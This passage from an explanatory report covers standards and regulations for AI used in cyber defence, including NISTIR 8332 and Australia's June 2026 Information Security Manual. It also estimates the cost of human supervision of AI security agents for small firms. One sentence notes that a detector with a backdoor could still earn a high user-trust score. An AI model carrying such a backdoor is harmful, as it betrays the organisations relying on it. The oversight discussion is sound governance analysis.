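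*An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (2022) describes NISTIR 8332, an American report that proposes a way to calculate a user's trust in an AI system. The score combines the user's experience with how relevant and sufficient the system's trustworthy characteristics are. A high score could help predict whether people will use a system, but it would be a poor reason to certify one, because a well-designed interface might improve the user's experience of a detector even if the detector has a backdoor.

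Australia has gone furthest in asking organisations to use AI for defence. The June 2026 edition of its Information Security Manual calls for "suitable" AI models to augment threat detection, vulnerability assessments, penetration tests and software security testing, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. An earlier control made boards or executive committees responsible for keeping AI secure, controllable and human-supervised. The government is therefore promoting both the use and the oversight of AI, without first asking whether staff trust the tools.

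This is consistent with the Department of Home Affairs' advice that agencies can do without frontier models, because a suitable model need not be advanced. A modest classifier may be enough to augment detection. However, the manual doesn't establish what makes a model suitable. Ghaith Kayed, who wrote the IDM article, suggests considering a model's performance under realistic conditions, its origin, its access to data and the human oversight of it. Without such criteria, an agency could meet the manual's wording by buying any product marketed as AI.

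| Law or standard | Does it apply to security AI? | What it mainly aims at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not, if cybersecurity is the tool's only purpose | Reliability and control, as a way to promote uptake |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Reliability and control |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Yes, if the tool uses a neural network | Reliability |
| NISTIR 8332 | It could | Users' trust |
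| Australian manual, June 2026 | Yes, directly | Adoption under control |

### Can small organisations afford control?

Close supervision costs a small firm much more per employee. If reviewing an AI tool takes five hours a week at £40 an hour, it costs £10,400 a year, or about £5 per employee in a company of 2,000 people and £867 in a company of 12. The smaller company may also have no one who can do the review. Taddeo and colleagues wanted any control to be feasible with the time and computing power available.

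A small firm can save money by delegating less. It might use AI to filter phishing emails and isolate ordinary laptops, but not to change its firewall or delete anything. The vendor can set these limits by default, so the firm doesn't need an expert to work them out.

A security company that runs an agent for many clients can also spread the work of supervision across them. Suppose it runs the same agent for 200 small clients, and the agent isolates ten laptops a week at each. An analyst who reviews a tenth of the 2,000 isolations, at six minutes each, needs 20 hours a week, or six minutes per client. If 1% of isolations are mistakes, her sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. A client that reviewed one of its own ten isolations would have a 1% chance of picking a mistake.

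Shared supervision works less well for an unusual client. If the agent keeps mistaking a dental practice's X-ray software for malware, the fault may hardly affect the average across 200 clients, so the practice needs a quick way to report problems. A bad update could also reach all the clients at once, and none could easily check the security company's work.

The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would apply a similar idea nationally by offering approved AI agents to many organisations. This might give small organisations better tools than they could choose for themselves, but it would also make them dependent on the suppliers of the underlying models. According to teiss, access to Anthropic's Mythos model stopped temporarily in 2026 after a US government order. A large bank could probably switch to another supplier or add night-shift staff, but a small charity would need a simpler fallback, such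 as conventional antivirus software that keeps running when the agent stops.

Small organisations have the most to gain from certificates because they are the least able to test products themselves, but they are also the most likely to stop checking once they see one. A label that only called a product "trustworthy" would give the office manager of a 12-person firm little to act on. A more useful label would list the attacks the testers tried, what the product may do without asking, who reviews its decisions and which number to ring if it locks everyone out.
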